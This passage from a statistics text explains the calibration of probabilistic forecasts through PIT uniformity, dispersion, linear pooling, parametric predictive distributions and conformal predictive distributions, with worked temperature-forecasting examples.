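The step vanishes only if q(x) = x. Different stated probabilities put their steps at different points, so the steps cannot cancel when the analyst pools the days. If the pooled density is flat, every step must be zero, so every stated probability must be right. Forecasts of 0 and 1 need a separate argument. If it sometimes rained after a forecast of 0, the PIT would equal 1 with positive probability, which is impossible for a uniform variable. When the stated probabilities vary continuously, the proof uses the same idea but adds up the steps over short ranges of x.

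With three possible outcomes, two different forecasts can have steps at the same point, and then their errors can cancel. Gneiting and Ranjan give an example, adapted here to dry, showery and wet days, in which the forecaster issues each of two forecasts half the time.

| | Dry | Showery | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Actual frequencies after it | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second forecast | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
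| Actual frequencies after it | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

After the first forecast, the PIT has density 1.5 below 0.5 and 0.5 above it. After the second, these values are reversed. The two densities average to 1 everywhere, so the forecaster is calibrated in probability although both forecasts are wrong. Someone judging forecasts therefore has to choose between the two properties for rainfall amounts, but not for rain probabilities.

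### Overdispersed and underdispersed forecasts

A uniform variable on [0, 1] has variance 1/12, or about 0.083, and a variable confined to that interval can have any variance from 0 to 1/4. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast overdispersed if the variance of its PIT is below 1/12, neutrally dispersed if it equals 1/12, and underdispersed if it is above 1/12. A small PIT variance indicates overdispersion because, when the predictive distributions are too wide, outcomes land near their centres and the PIT values bunch around 0.5.

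Suppose the meteorologist has the right mean m but states the wrong standard deviation, r times the true one. The variance of the PIT is then arcsin(1/(1 + r²))/(2π). At r = 1, the arcsine of 1/2 is π/6, which gives exactly 1/12. With a true standard deviation of 2 degrees:

| Stated standard deviation | Variance of the PIT | Coverage of the central 90% interval | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.111 | 78% | underdispersed |
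| 2 | 0.083 | 90% | neutral |
| 2.5 | 0.064 | 96% | overdispersed |

Dispersion in this sense depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas sharpness depends only on the forecasts. Neutral dispersion is necessary but not sufficient for calibration in probability.

The labels are also unreliable when the forecasts are biased. The PIT with density 2u in the first section came from forecasts that were too cold but had correct central intervals. Its variance is 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18, or 0.056, so under the criterion those forecasts count as strongly overdispersed. The bias shows in the mean of the PIT, which is 2/3 instead of 1/2, so an analyst should check the mean before interpreting the variance.

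### Averaging calibrated forecasts

People who have several forecasts of the same quantity often combine them by taking a weighted average of the distribution functions, known as the linear pool:

F(y) = w₁F₁(y) + … + wₖFₖ(y), with positive weights that sum to 1.

Hora proved in 2004 that such an average of two different calibrated density forecasts is never calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan show in which direction the average is miscalibrated, and extend Hora's result to any number of forecasts and to forecasts with jumps.

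Their proof uses the fact that the PIT of the average is the average of the PITs, Z = w₁Z₁ + … + wₖZₖ, because each term of the formula for Z is linear in F. The variance of Z is therefore the sum of wᵢwⱼ·cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) over all pairs. No covariance can exceed the largest of the individual variances, and the products wᵢwⱼ sum to 1, so the variance of Z cannot exceed that largest variance. If all the components are calibrated, this bound is 1/12. The variance of Z reaches it only if the components always have the same PIT values, which distinct forecasts practically never do. Otherwise the variance is smaller, and the average is overdispersed.

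The meteorologist with the map and the colleague without it both give calibrated forecasts, and their PIT values have a correlation of 0.79. The PIT of an equally weighted average of the two forecasts has variance (1 + 0.79)/2 × 1/12, or about 0.074. This is less than the 1/12, or about 0.083, of a calibrated forecast, so the average overstates the uncertainty.

Gneiting and Ranjan simulated a case with three forecasters. The outcome is

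Y = X₀ + X₁ + X₂ + 1.1·X₃ + ε,

where all the terms on the right are independent standard normal variables apart from the factor 1.1. Everyone sees X₀, and each forecaster also sees one of X₁, X₂ and X₃. Each issues the correct distribution given what he sees, so all three are ideal. On 500 test cases, their PIT variances were 0.081, 0.086 and 0.085, which are all within sampling error of 1/12. The linear pool, with weights fitted on 500 other cases, had a PIT variance of 0.066. Its typical standard deviation was 1.94, wider than that of any of its components (1.73 to 1.79), although it drew on the information of all three.

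The pool still scored better than the best single forecaster on the average logarithm of the density at the outcome (−1.92 against −1.99, where higher is better), because its extra information outweighed its excess width. Two corrections kept the information and removed most of the excess width. The first shrinks every component around its median by a common factor, here 0.78, before averaging. The second applies the distribution function of a beta variable to the averaged distribution function, which can spread out PIT values that bunch in the middle. The corrected pools had PIT variances of 0.081 and 0.084 and typical standard deviations of 1.62 and 1.57, and both scored −1.89.

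The same pattern appeared in real two-day-ahead forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. Over 559 days, forecasts based on eight weather centres had PIT variances of 0.067 to 0.074, so they were already somewhat overdispersed. Their linear pool had a PIT variance of 0.057.

Averaging can also help when the components are underdispersed, as forecasts often are in practice, because the extra width moves the average towards calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan offer this as an explanation for the linear pool's success. But if the components are ideal and differ, their average can never be the correct distribution given all of them. A correct distribution would have a PIT variance of 1/12.

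### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and Katzfuss qualify their aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration with the phrase "on the basis of the available information set". Gneiting and colleagues had already pursued this aim with 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre in the north-western United States. Two of the methods had PIT histograms that looked uniform. The first used the latest observation and recent forecast errors, and its central 90% intervals had an average width of 7.5 metres per second. The second also used measurements from nearby towers, and its intervals averaged 5.3 metres per second. A grid operator would prefer the second because, as Resin (2023) explains in *Model Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, a sharper forecast typically leads to better decisions and smaller losses if it is calibrated.

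The aim rests on a conjecture that Gneiting and colleagues call the sharpness principle, which holds that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to issuing ideal forecasts. They deliberately state it loosely and offer two readings. Under the first, forecasts that met a sufficiently strict form of calibration would be ideal. Under the second, which is weaker, any sufficiently calibrated forecaster's forecasts are at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's.

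Calibration in probability is not strict enough for either, as their counterexample shows. In a numerical version of it, half of all days are changeable, with temperatures from N(20, 4²), and half are settled, with temperatures from N(20, 1²). The ideal forecaster issues these distributions. A rival also knows which kind of day it is, but issues equal mixtures of N(20, 4²) and N(20, 2²) on changeable days and of N(20, 2²) and N(20, 1²) on settled days.

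The rival's quantiles on settled days lie exactly half as far from 20 as those on changeable days. If the p-quantile on changeable days is 20 + d, its true coverage averaged over both kinds of day is

½·Φ(d/4) + ½·Φ((d/2)/1) = ½·Φ(d/4) + ½·Φ(d/2).

The right-hand side is also the value of the rival's changeable-day distribution function at 20 + d, which is p by definition. The rival is therefore calibrated in probability. He is also sharper than the ideal forecaster. His forecasts have an average variance of 6.25 rather than 8.5, and his central 90% intervals are narrower on average. But those intervals contain the temperature on only 81% of changeable days and on 99% of settled days. A user who picked the sharpest forecaster with a uniform PIT would reject the ideal one and run short of reserves when the weather is changeable.

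Gneiting and colleagues prove the weaker reading for a forecaster who issues the same distribution F every time. If he is calibrated, F must be the average of nature's distributions. Its variance is then the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, so it cannot be smaller than the average variance of the ideal forecasts. In 2007, they did not know whether a forecaster whose distributions vary could be both marginally calibrated and calibrated in probability and still be sharper than the ideal forecaster.

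Auto-calibration is enough, at least if sharpness means a small average variance. Under auto-calibration, the variance of F is the variance of Y given F. Compare this with an ideal forecaster whose information A includes everything in F. By the law of total variance,

E[var(Y | F)] = E[var(Y | A)] + E[var(E(Y | A) | F)].

The last term cannot be negative, so the auto-calibrated forecaster is never sharper than the ideal one. For yes-or-no outcomes, a uniform randomised PIT guarantees auto-calibration, and a user can safely prefer the sharper of two calibrated forecasters. For temperatures or wind speeds, a uniform PIT alone is not enough to justify that preference.

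## Shen, Liu and Xie's requirement of correct coverage for every parameter value

The meteorologist in the earlier examples knew that the temperature would follow N(m, 2²) once she had read the map. Forecasters usually know less. A forecaster at a new weather station may assume that noon temperatures are independent and normal, but have only five days of readings to estimate their mean and standard deviation. If she forecasts as though these estimates were the true values, she ignores part of her uncertainty.

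Under the standard Shen, Liu and Xie (2018) set in *Prediction with confidence*, her forecasts must be calibrated in probability whatever the true mean and standard deviation are.

### The definition

A parametric model is a family of distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. In the normal model, θ consists of the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The forecaster observes X₁, …, Xₙ and issues a predictive distribution for the next observation Y without knowing θ.

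Shen and colleagues treat her method as a function Q(x₁, …, xₙ; y) of the past data and a candidate outcome y, and require two things:

- For any fixed data, Q is a distribution function in y.
- For every θ, the value of Q at the real outcome is uniform on [0, 1] when θ generates both the data and the outcome.

The value of Q at the real outcome is the PIT, so the second condition is

P_θ(Q(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1 and every θ.

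The forecaster's 90% quantile then has 90% coverage whether the true mean is 5 degrees or 35. A forecaster who issued N(20, 2²) regardless of the data would meet the condition only if μ = 20 and σ = 2.

Q is not the conditional distribution of Y given the data. For independent normal temperatures, that distribution is N(μ, σ²), which the forecaster can't compute. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020) explain in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* that any method that gives an upper prediction limit at each level also gives a predictive distribution, with those limits as its quantiles. Under the 2018 definition, all the limits have exactly the right coverage.

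Many methods achieve this only approximately. An exact method has a uniform PIT at the actual sample size. With an asymptotic method, the distribution of the PIT approaches uniformity as n grows, so the guarantee is weak for a small sample, such as five readings.

### Five readings from a normal distribution

Suppose the five temperatures have sample mean x̄ = 20 and sample standard deviation s = 2, computed with the divisor n − 1. The simplest forecasting method, called the plug-in method, substitutes these estimates for the unknown parameters and gives the forecast N(20, 2²). The central 95% interval of this forecast is x̄ ± 1.96s.

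To find the true coverage of this interval, consider the forecast error Y − x̄. The next temperature has variance σ², and the mean of five readings has variance σ²/5, so the error has variance 1.2σ². It is also independent of s. Therefore

T = (Y − x̄)/(s√1.2)

has Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, whatever μ and σ are. The plug-in interval contains Y exactly when |T| ≤ 1.96/√1.2 = 1.789, so its coverage is

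P(|T| ≤ 1.789) ≈ 0.852.

The nominal 95% interval misses about 15% of the time instead of 5%. If the forecaster knew σ and had to estimate only the mean, the interval x̄ ± 1.96σ would have 92.6% coverage. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from estimating the standard deviation.

The same calculation shows how to correct the forecast. Let T₄ be the distribution function of the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and issue

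Q(y) = T₄((y − x̄)/(s√1.2)).

At the real outcome, this equals T₄(T), which is uniform because T₄ is the distribution function of T. It is uniform for every μ and σ, so this predictive distribution is exact.

| | Plug-in normal forecast | t-based forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Central 95% interval | 16.1 to 23.9 | 13.9 to 26.1 |
| PIT if the outcome is 23 | 0.933 | 0.879 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 85.2% | 95% |

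The argument works because T is a pivot, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the parameters. Tian and colleagues trace the t-based interval to Fisher, who derived it in 1935. Proschan obtained the same interval by a frequentist argument in 1953 and suggested the name "prediction interval".

The plug-in method improves with more data. Its 95% interval has coverage of 90.6% with 10 readings, 92.9% with 20 and 94.2% with 50, so doubling the sample roughly halves the error. This matches the general result that, under regularity conditions, the plug-in method's coverage error is of order 1/n. The method is therefore asymptotically correct, even though it performs badly at n = 5.

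In 1990, Beran proposed a correction that a forecaster can use when no pivot is available, based on estimating the distribution of the plug-in PIT. She simulates many data sets and outcomes from the fitted model, refits the model to each data set, and records the PIT of each simulated outcome. If H is the distribution function of these PIT values and G is the plug-in forecast, the corrected forecast is H(G(y)). Its coverage error is of order 1/n², and for the normal model it reproduces the t-based forecast exactly. The correction is large with five readings, where the 97.5% quantile of the corrected forecast is the 99.88% quantile of the fitted normal distribution.

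### Averaging over a confidence distribution

Shen and colleagues give a general method for building predictive distributions from a confidence distribution. A confidence distribution is a distribution over the parameter, computed from the data, whose quantiles are valid confidence limits at every level. For example, if σ is known, N(x̄, σ²/n) is a confidence distribution for μ, and its 95% quantile is the usual 95% upper confidence limit. The parameter is fixed, and the distribution only summarises its confidence limits.

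A confidence distribution is defined similarly to Q. Its distribution function, evaluated at the true parameter, must be uniformly distributed over repeated samples. *Homeostasis phenomenon in predictive inference when using a wrong learning model* (2020) accordingly describes a predictive distribution as an extension of a confidence distribution from a parameter to a random new observation.

The method averages the model's forecasts over the confidence distribution. If G_θ(y) is the probability of an outcome of y or less under θ, and C is the confidence distribution, then

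Q(y) = ∫ G_θ(y) dC(θ).

An example with one unknown parameter shows the steps. Suppose emergency calls arrive at random at an unknown constant rate θ, and an analyst observes until the fifth call, which comes after t = 100 minutes. The product of the rate and this waiting time has a gamma distribution with shape 5 and scale 1, whatever the rate is. Dividing a gamma variable of this kind by 100 therefore gives a confidence distribution for θ. For a given θ, the probability that the next call takes longer than w minutes is e^(−θw). The average of this probability over the confidence distribution is

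(1 + w/t)^(−5).

This forecast is exact because the ratio of the next waiting time to the total time so far exceeds r with probability (1 + r)^(−5), whatever the rate. Martin and Lingham (2014), in *Prior-free probabilistic prediction of future observations*, derive the corresponding result for any later arrival. The analyst's 95% quantile for the wait is 82 minutes. The plug-in method, which uses the estimated rate of 5 calls per 100 minutes, gives 60 minutes, and its coverage is only 90.4%.

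Few models allow the integral to be solved by hand, so forecasters usually approximate it by simulation:

1. Draw a parameter value from the confidence distribution.
2. Compute the model's distribution function G_θ(y) for that value.
3. Repeat many times and average the results.

They can also draw one outcome from the model at each parameter value and use the quantiles of the simulated outcomes. For the five temperatures, each repetition takes a chi-squared variable K with 4 degrees of freedom and a standard normal variable Z, and sets

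σ* = s/√(K/4), μ* = x̄ − σ*Z/√5.

A simulated temperature is μ* + σ*Z′, where Z′ is another standard normal variable. This equals x̄ + σ*(Z′ − Z/√5). The term in brackets is normal with variance 1.2, and dividing it by √(K/4) gives √1.2 times a t variable with 4 degrees of freedom. The simulation therefore reproduces the exact t-based forecast.

Coverage depends on the distribution chosen for the parameter. A popular shortcut averages the model's forecasts over bootstrap estimates, which come from refitting the model to simulated or resampled data. Tian and colleagues show that its coverage error is of order 1/n, like that of the plug-in method. Harris showed in 1989 that, for a large class of models, this average is asymptotically closer to the true distribution than the plug-in forecast in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A forecast can therefore improve on average without a better order of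 coverage error.

The guarantee for confidence distributions is also less general than the two examples suggest. According to Tian and colleagues, Shen and colleagues prove that their prediction intervals are asymptotically correct when the parameter is a single number. With several parameters, even the definition of a confidence distribution is still an open question. The exact result in the normal model comes from the pivot.

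### Efficiency and an application

Exact calibration still leaves the forecaster a choice of confidence distribution. Suppose σ is known. She could ignore four of her five readings and use N(x₁, σ²) as the confidence distribution for μ, which gives the forecast N(x₁, 2σ²). Using all five gives N(x̄, 1.2σ²). Both forecasts are exactly calibrated for every μ, but the intervals from the single reading are 29% wider. A more concentrated confidence distribution gives a sharper forecast here. Shen (2017) addresses such questions of efficiency and optimality, alongside the theory of validity, in *Advances in confidence distribution*.

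Even with the best use of a small sample, a forecaster needs a wider interval than one who knows μ and σ. With five readings, the half-width of the t-based 95% interval is 3.04s, which averages about 2.86σ. If μ and σ were known, it would be 1.96σ.

Shen's dissertation applies the approach to forecasting the number of applications that a government agency will receive. Successive numbers in such a series can depend on each other. When they do, the approach averages the model's conditional distribution for the next number, given the past ones, over the confidence distribution for the parameter. In the earlier autoregressive example, with an unknown coefficient ρ in place of 0.5, it would average the distributions N(ρxₙ, 1) over a confidence distribution for ρ.

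### Bayesian and fiducial prediction

A Bayesian forecaster also averages the model's forecasts over a distribution for the parameter, in her case the posterior she gets by updating a prior with the data. Shen presents the confidence-distribution approach as a common framework for Bayesian, fiducial and frequentist prediction.

Fisher's fiducial method gives a distribution for the parameter without using a prior. For a reading x = μ + z, where z is a standard normal error, Fisher rewrote the equation as μ = x − z and treated the randomness of z as uncertainty about μ, which gives μ the distribution N(x, 1). Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2007), in *Confidence distribution (CD)*, describe a confidence distribution as essentially Fisher's fiducial distribution with the interpretation of Jerzy Neyman, who justified confidence limits by their coverage in repeated samples.

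The three approaches can give the same forecast. Tian and colleagues prove that the prior 1/σ gives exact Bayesian prediction limits in every location-scale family, where the unknown parameters only shift and stretch a known continuous distribution. A generalised fiducial distribution leads to the same limits, which for normal data are the t-based limits.

With other priors, coverage may not be exact. For the normal model with both parameters unknown, Jeffreys' general rule gives the prior 1/σ². With five readings, the resulting 95% interval, x̄ ± 2.52s, has 91.7% coverage.

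An informative prior makes coverage depend on the true parameter. Suppose σ is known to be 2 and the forecaster's prior for μ is N(20, 1.5²). If μ is drawn from this prior, her forecasts are ideal given the data and therefore calibrated in probability. But if the station's true mean is 23, the prior pulls her estimate towards 20, and after five readings the next temperature falls below her stated median only 35% of the time. She would accept this, since she considers a mean of 23 unlikely. Her forecasts fail Shen, Liu and Xie's requirement, however, because it requires correct coverage at every value of μ, including 23.

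Exact calibration is therefore valuable to users who do not share the forecaster's prior. But it prevents her from using what she knows about the station to narrow her intervals at likely values of μ if this would make their coverage incorrect at unlikely ones.

### When the model is wrong

Requiring correct coverage for every parameter value still assumes that one of those values is true. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, study the case where the model doesn't contain the true distribution. As the sample grows, a Bayesian forecaster's posterior concentrates on the distribution in the model that is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Her forecast approaches that distribution, so more data removes the error in the estimates but not the error in the distribution's shape.

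In one simulation, the outcomes are log-normal, but the forecaster uses a gamma model with a fixed shape. The table gives the coverage of her upper prediction limits in 1,000 simulated data sets, before and after Wu and Martin's proposed correction.

| Nominal coverage | Gamma model | Corrected gamma model | True log-normal distribution | Average power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 0.670 |
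| 95% | 87.6% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 0.506 |
| 99% | 93.9% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 0.322 |

Simulation error accounts for deviations of about a percentage point, but not for the shortfall at 99%. With unlimited data, the coverage of the gamma model's 99% limit would be 93.7%. The shortfall also persists with more data in their regression example. When the errors were skewed but the model assumed they were normal, the plug-in method's 99% limit had 96.7% coverage with 100 observations and 96.5% with 400. The corrected limits had 99.1% and 98.8%.

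The correction raises the model's density to a power η before averaging over the posterior, and rescales the result so that it integrates to 1. For a normal density, this changes the variance from σ² to σ²/η, so a power below 1 widens the forecast. Since the true distribution is unknown, the algorithm uses the bootstrap to choose η for a given upper limit:

1. Draw many samples from the data with replacement, and compute the limit from each sample with a trial value of η.
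2. Find the share of the original observations at or below each limit, and average these shares to estimate the coverage.
3. Lower η if the estimated coverage is too low, raise it if the coverage is too high, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

The posterior for each bootstrap sample does not change with η, so the algorithm computes it only once. For independent data, a run with 200 bootstrap samples takes seconds. Wu and Martin extend the method to time series and spatial data with forms of the bootstrap that preserve the dependence.

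If the model is wrong only in its spread, a single power can correct the whole distribution. For example, if the forecaster fixes the variance of a normal model at 40% of its true value, the right power is 0.4 at every level. With 400 observations, the algorithm's selected power averaged between 0.403 and 0.408.

For the gamma model, the last column of the table shows a different power at each level. The value that corrects the 99% limit makes the 90% limit too high. The difference can even change the direction of the correction. When a normal model with the right mean and variance faces outcomes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the power for an upper limit with miss probability α is, in large samples,

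η = 2·(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/ln(2α))².

This is 1.27 for the 90% limit and 0.71 for the 99% limit, so the forecast must become narrower for one and wider for the other, and no single power makes the PIT uniform.

Wu and Martin aim for correct coverage at a chosen level and do not claim to recover the true distribution. Their definition of calibration applies to one level and allows coverage above the nominal value. This suits an insurer who needs a reliable 99% limit for next year's losses. Someone who needs the entire predictive distribution would have to enlarge the model or avoid a parametric model, as Vovk and his co-authors do by extending the requirement to all independent, identically distributed data.

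### Comparison with the earlier definitions

Dawid, Gneiting and Katzfuss, and Shen and colleagues all require uniform PIT values, but over different kinds of repetition.

| | Dawid | Gneiting and Katzfuss | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | The sequence of outcomes, from which the forecasts follow | The forecast and the outcome | The past data and the next outcome, with the parameter fixed |
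| Distributions for which the property must hold | Any joint distribution that could govern both forecasts and outcomes | The one joint distribution in the prediction space | Every distribution in the model |
| Must the PIT values be independent? | Yes | No | No |

A forecast that satisfies Shen and colleagues' condition is also calibrated in Gneiting and Katzfuss's sense if the parameter is drawn at random. The PIT is uniform for each parameter value, so it is also uniform when averaged over any distribution of parameter values. The converse is false. For example, the forecaster with the prior N(20, 1.5²) is calibrated on average over stations with different means, but not at a station whose mean is 23.

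Uniformity over repeated samples also doesn't ensure uniform PIT values for a forecaster who never updates her sample. Suppose the mean of her five readings is one standard error below the true mean. If she keeps issuing the same t-based forecast, only 33% of future temperatures will fall below its median in the long run. Her method is still exact over repeated samples because other samples would have erred in the other direction, but an analyst who collects PIT values from this one station will see the bias of her sample.

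These PIT values are also dependent, since every forecast error contains the same error in x̄. The errors for two future days have a correlation of 1/6. Vovk and colleagues point out a similar dependence in nonparametric forecasts that reuse the same past data. They restore independence by adding each case to the data as soon as its outcome is known.

In the normal model, t-based forecasts updated after each new temperature also have the independent, uniform PIT values that Dawid's criterion requires, although none of them is the true distribution N(μ, σ²). Successive PIT values are independent because the updated mean and standard deviation are independent of the PIT value just observed, and later forecasts depend on past temperatures only through these two numbers.

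### Whether validity belongs in the definition

Shen and colleagues include a uniform PIT in their definition of "predictive distribution." Schweder and Hjort, in their 2016 book on confidence distributions, keep validity separate from the definition and call a calibrated predictive distribution a "prediction confidence distribution."

Vovk and colleagues defended the stricter definition in 2017 with their uniqueness result for the PIT. When the distribution of Y is known, monotonicity and uniformity together identify its distribution function, so it is natural to require both when the distribution is unknown. The definition also prevents a forecaster from presenting whatever curve is convenient as a predictive distribution.

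But under this definition, whether a forecast counts as a predictive distribution depends on the assumptions. The t-based forecast is a predictive distribution if temperatures are normal, but not if they follow a Laplace distribution. Since the forecaster rarely knows which is true, she can't be sure whether she has issued a predictive distribution. The stricter usage is also awkward for methods that turn uncalibrated forecasts into calibrated ones, because the input needs a name too. When Vovk and colleagues introduced such a method in 2019, they followed Schweder and Hjort in naming the input. The looser usage is more practical for evaluating forecasts, because an analyst can call a forecast a predictive distribution before knowing whether it is calibrated.

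## Building calibrated predictive distributions without a parametric model

The t-based forecast has exact coverage for every mean and standard deviation, but only if temperatures are normal. In 2017, Vovk and colleagues, including Shen and Xie from the parametric work, kept the requirement of a uniform PIT but dropped the parametric family. Each case is a pair (x, y), where x is what the forecaster knows in advance, such as a morning reading, and y is the outcome. The PIT must be uniform for every joint distribution P of such pairs, provided that the past cases and the new one are independent and identically distributed (IID) with distribution P.

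No forecaster can estimate an arbitrary P well from a small sample. The method works because it relies only on the order of the cases, which has the same distribution under every P.

### The Dempster–Hill procedure

The idea is older than the general theory. Vovk traces it to Jeffreys, who asked in 1932 how likely a third measurement is to fall between the first two. If all three come from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the answer is one third. Fisher rejected the argument, but Dempster in 1963 and Hill in 1968 extended it to any number of observations. The n past outcomes divide the line into n + 1 intervals, and the next outcome falls in each with probability 1/(n + 1). Between the i-th and the (i + 1)-th smallest past outcome, the predictive distribution is therefore

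Q(y) = (i + τ)/(n + 1),

where τ is a random number, uniform on [0, 1], that plays the same role as V in the randomised PIT.

Without the normal model, small samples limit the coverage of bounded prediction intervals. Five readings define six intervals, each with probability 1/6 of containing the next reading, so the range from the lowest to the highest reading has 67% coverage, and no wider bounded interval is available. A central 95% interval needs at least 39 readings, because the probability beyond each extreme reading, 1/(n + 1), must not exceed 2.5%. The t-based forecast gives a 95% interval from five readings, but the shape of its tails comes from the normal assumption.

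The procedure also ignores x. Genest and Kalbfleisch objected in 1988 that it would be truly useful only once someone extended it to regression.

### The Least Squares Prediction Machine

Vovk and colleagues provided this extension with their Least Squares Prediction Machine. Suppose a forecaster predicts the noon temperature from the morning reading with a straight line fitted by least squares. For each candidate outcome y, she adds the case (x, y) to her data, refits the line and computes the residuals of all n + 1 cases. If i of the past residuals lie below the new one, then Q(y) = (i + τ)/(n + 1), as before. The result is nearly the same as adding each past residual to the point forecast and applying the Dempster–Hill procedure to the n resulting values. Without any predictors, the two procedures are identical.

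Q is a distribution function only if it never decreases as y increases. It can decrease because the candidate outcome pulls the fitted line towards itself. For example, if a line through the origin is fitted to one past case at x = −0.9 and a new case at x = 1, raising the candidate outcome by one degree raises the new residual by 0.45 degrees but the past residual by 0.50. The new residual can therefore drop in rank as the candidate outcome gets warmer.

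With ordinary residuals, Q can fail to increase only if the new case has a leverage of at least 0.5, meaning that its fitted value moves by at least half of any change in its outcome. Here the leverage is 0.55. Dividing each residual by √(1 − leverage) gives "studentised" residuals, with which Q always increases.

To measure how much the machine loses by being valid under every P, Vovk and colleagues compare it with a forecaster who assumes that the errors are normal and estimates only the line and the standard deviation. If the errors are normal, the difference between the two distribution functions at any given point has a standard deviation of at most about 0.30/√n in large samples, or 0.03 with 100 past cases. If the errors are not normal, the machine remains calibrated in probability, but the forecaster generally does not.

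### The split-conformal procedure

Least squares has convenient formulas for refitting. For most other methods, refitting for every candidate outcome takes too long, and it is hard to check that Q increases. Forecasters with enough data avoid both problems by splitting it:

1. Divide the past cases into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit any point-forecasting method to the training set, and don't change it afterwards.
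3. Compute the residual rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ of each calibration case, where ŷᵢ is its point forecast.
4. Compute the point forecast ŷ for the new case and draw τ uniformly from [0, 1].
5. For every candidate outcome y, set

Q(y) = [#{rᵢ < y − ŷ} + τ·(1 + #{rᵢ = y − ŷ})]/(n + 1).

The symbol # counts the calibration residuals that satisfy the condition. Because the fitted method no longer depends on y, raising y cannot reduce the number of residuals below it, so Q never decreases.

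The proof that Q(Y) is uniform uses only symmetry. Hold the training set fixed. The calibration cases and the new case are then n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and so are their residuals. Suppose first that there are no ties. Every ordering of the n + 1 residuals is equally likely, so the number K of calibration residuals below the new one is equally likely to be 0, 1, …, n. At the real outcome,

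Q(Y) = (K + τ)/(n + 1).

If K = k, Q(Y) is uniform on the interval between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1). The n + 1 intervals have equal lengths and equal probabilities, and they fill [0, 1] without overlap, so Q(Y) is uniform on [0, 1].

Suppose m of the n + 1 residuals are tied at one value and k lie below it. The new case's residual is among the tied ones with probability m/(n + 1). When it is, Q(Y) = (k + mτ)/(n + 1), which spreads that probability evenly over an interval of length m/(n + 1).

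The proof doesn't depend on the point forecasts being accurate. Poor forecasts produce large residuals and a wide predictive distribution, but the PIT is still uniform. The cases don't need to be fully independent, only exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

### An example with nine residuals

Suppose the calibration residuals are −4, −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 degrees, and the point forecast for tomorrow is 20. A candidate outcome of 22.5 has a residual of 2.5, which is above six of the nine, so Q(22.5) = (6 + τ)/10, which lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

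| Candidate outcome | Its residual | Calibration residuals below | Range of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −5 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 18 | −2 | 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 22.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 23 | 3 | 6, with one equal | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 27 | 7 | 9 | 0.9 to 1 |

If the forecaster draws τ = 0.4, she issues a value of 0.64 at 22.5. She can also publish the whole band between τ = 0 and τ = 1. The band's thickness is 1/(n + 1) except at the nine steps. With 999 residuals, the thickness between steps would be 0.001, so the draw of τ would hardly matter.

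Q equals τ/10 for every candidate temperature below 16 degrees. The method assigns a tenth of the probability to that region, but the data don't determine how it is distributed there. The interval from 16 to 26 degrees has 80% coverage, and a central 90% interval would need at least 19 residuals.

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for fitting the forecasts, since some are set aside for calibration. Cross-conformal methods divide the data into several parts, use each in turn for calibration, and combine the resulting distributions. According to Vovk, these methods are well calibrated in practice but lose the exact guarantee.

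### Variation between calibration samples

The sixth smallest residual is 2, so the forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that the temperature will be at or below 22. Like the coverage of the t-based forecast, this probability is correct on average over samples, but not for the particular nine residuals she has.

The size of this error follows from the PIT. Let H be the true distribution function of the residuals, and assume that it is continuous. The true coverage of the sixth smallest residual is H evaluated at that residual. Since H turns the nine residuals into nine independent uniform numbers, the coverage has the distribution of the sixth smallest of nine uniform numbers, which is the beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. Its mean is 0.6, and its standard deviation is

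√(6·4/(10²·11)) ≈ 0.148.

The true coverage of the nominal 60% quantile is below 50% in about a quarter of calibration samples, because this happens whenever at least six of nine uniform numbers fall below 0.5. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the lower tail of the beta distribution in this way to find how often an unfavourable sample occurs. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the beta distribution still gives a lower bound on the coverage when residuals can tie.

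*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) calculates how many calibration cases a forecaster needs to control this variation. She needs 128 cases for a nominal 90% prediction set to have true coverage within 5 percentage points of 90% with probability 95%, and 3,448 cases to bring it within 1 percentage point with the same probability. These numbers hold for any continuous distribution of the residuals and any forecasting method.

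The PIT values of forecasts that share a calibration sample are therefore dependent. Suppose tomorrow's residual falls below the sixth-smallest calibration residual. The ten residuals known by then divide the line into eleven equally likely intervals, and seven of these lie below that calibration residual. The residual on the following day therefore falls below it with probability 7/11, or 64%. If tomorrow's residual is above it, the probability is 6/11, or 55%.

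Vovk (2017) points out in *Universally consistent predictive distributions* that a uniform probability integral transform (PIT) on each occasion does not by itself guarantee correct long-run frequencies. If a forecaster uses the same nine residuals for years, the frequency of outcomes below her 60% quantile will settle at the true coverage for her sample, which could be 45% or 75%.

She can remove the dependence by adding each new residual to the calibration set as soon as she knows the outcome. She then ranks the next residual against ten others instead of nine. All orderings of the eleven residuals are equally likely, so the order of the first ten doesn't help predict where the eleventh will fall among them. Since each PIT value depends only on a rank and a fresh τ, the successive values are independent as well as uniform, and by the law of large numbers the frequencies approach their nominal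 levels. In 2019, Vovk and colleagues suggested that this result could help programmers debug software, since correct code run on simulated IID data must produce independent and uniform values.

### Repairing an existing forecaster

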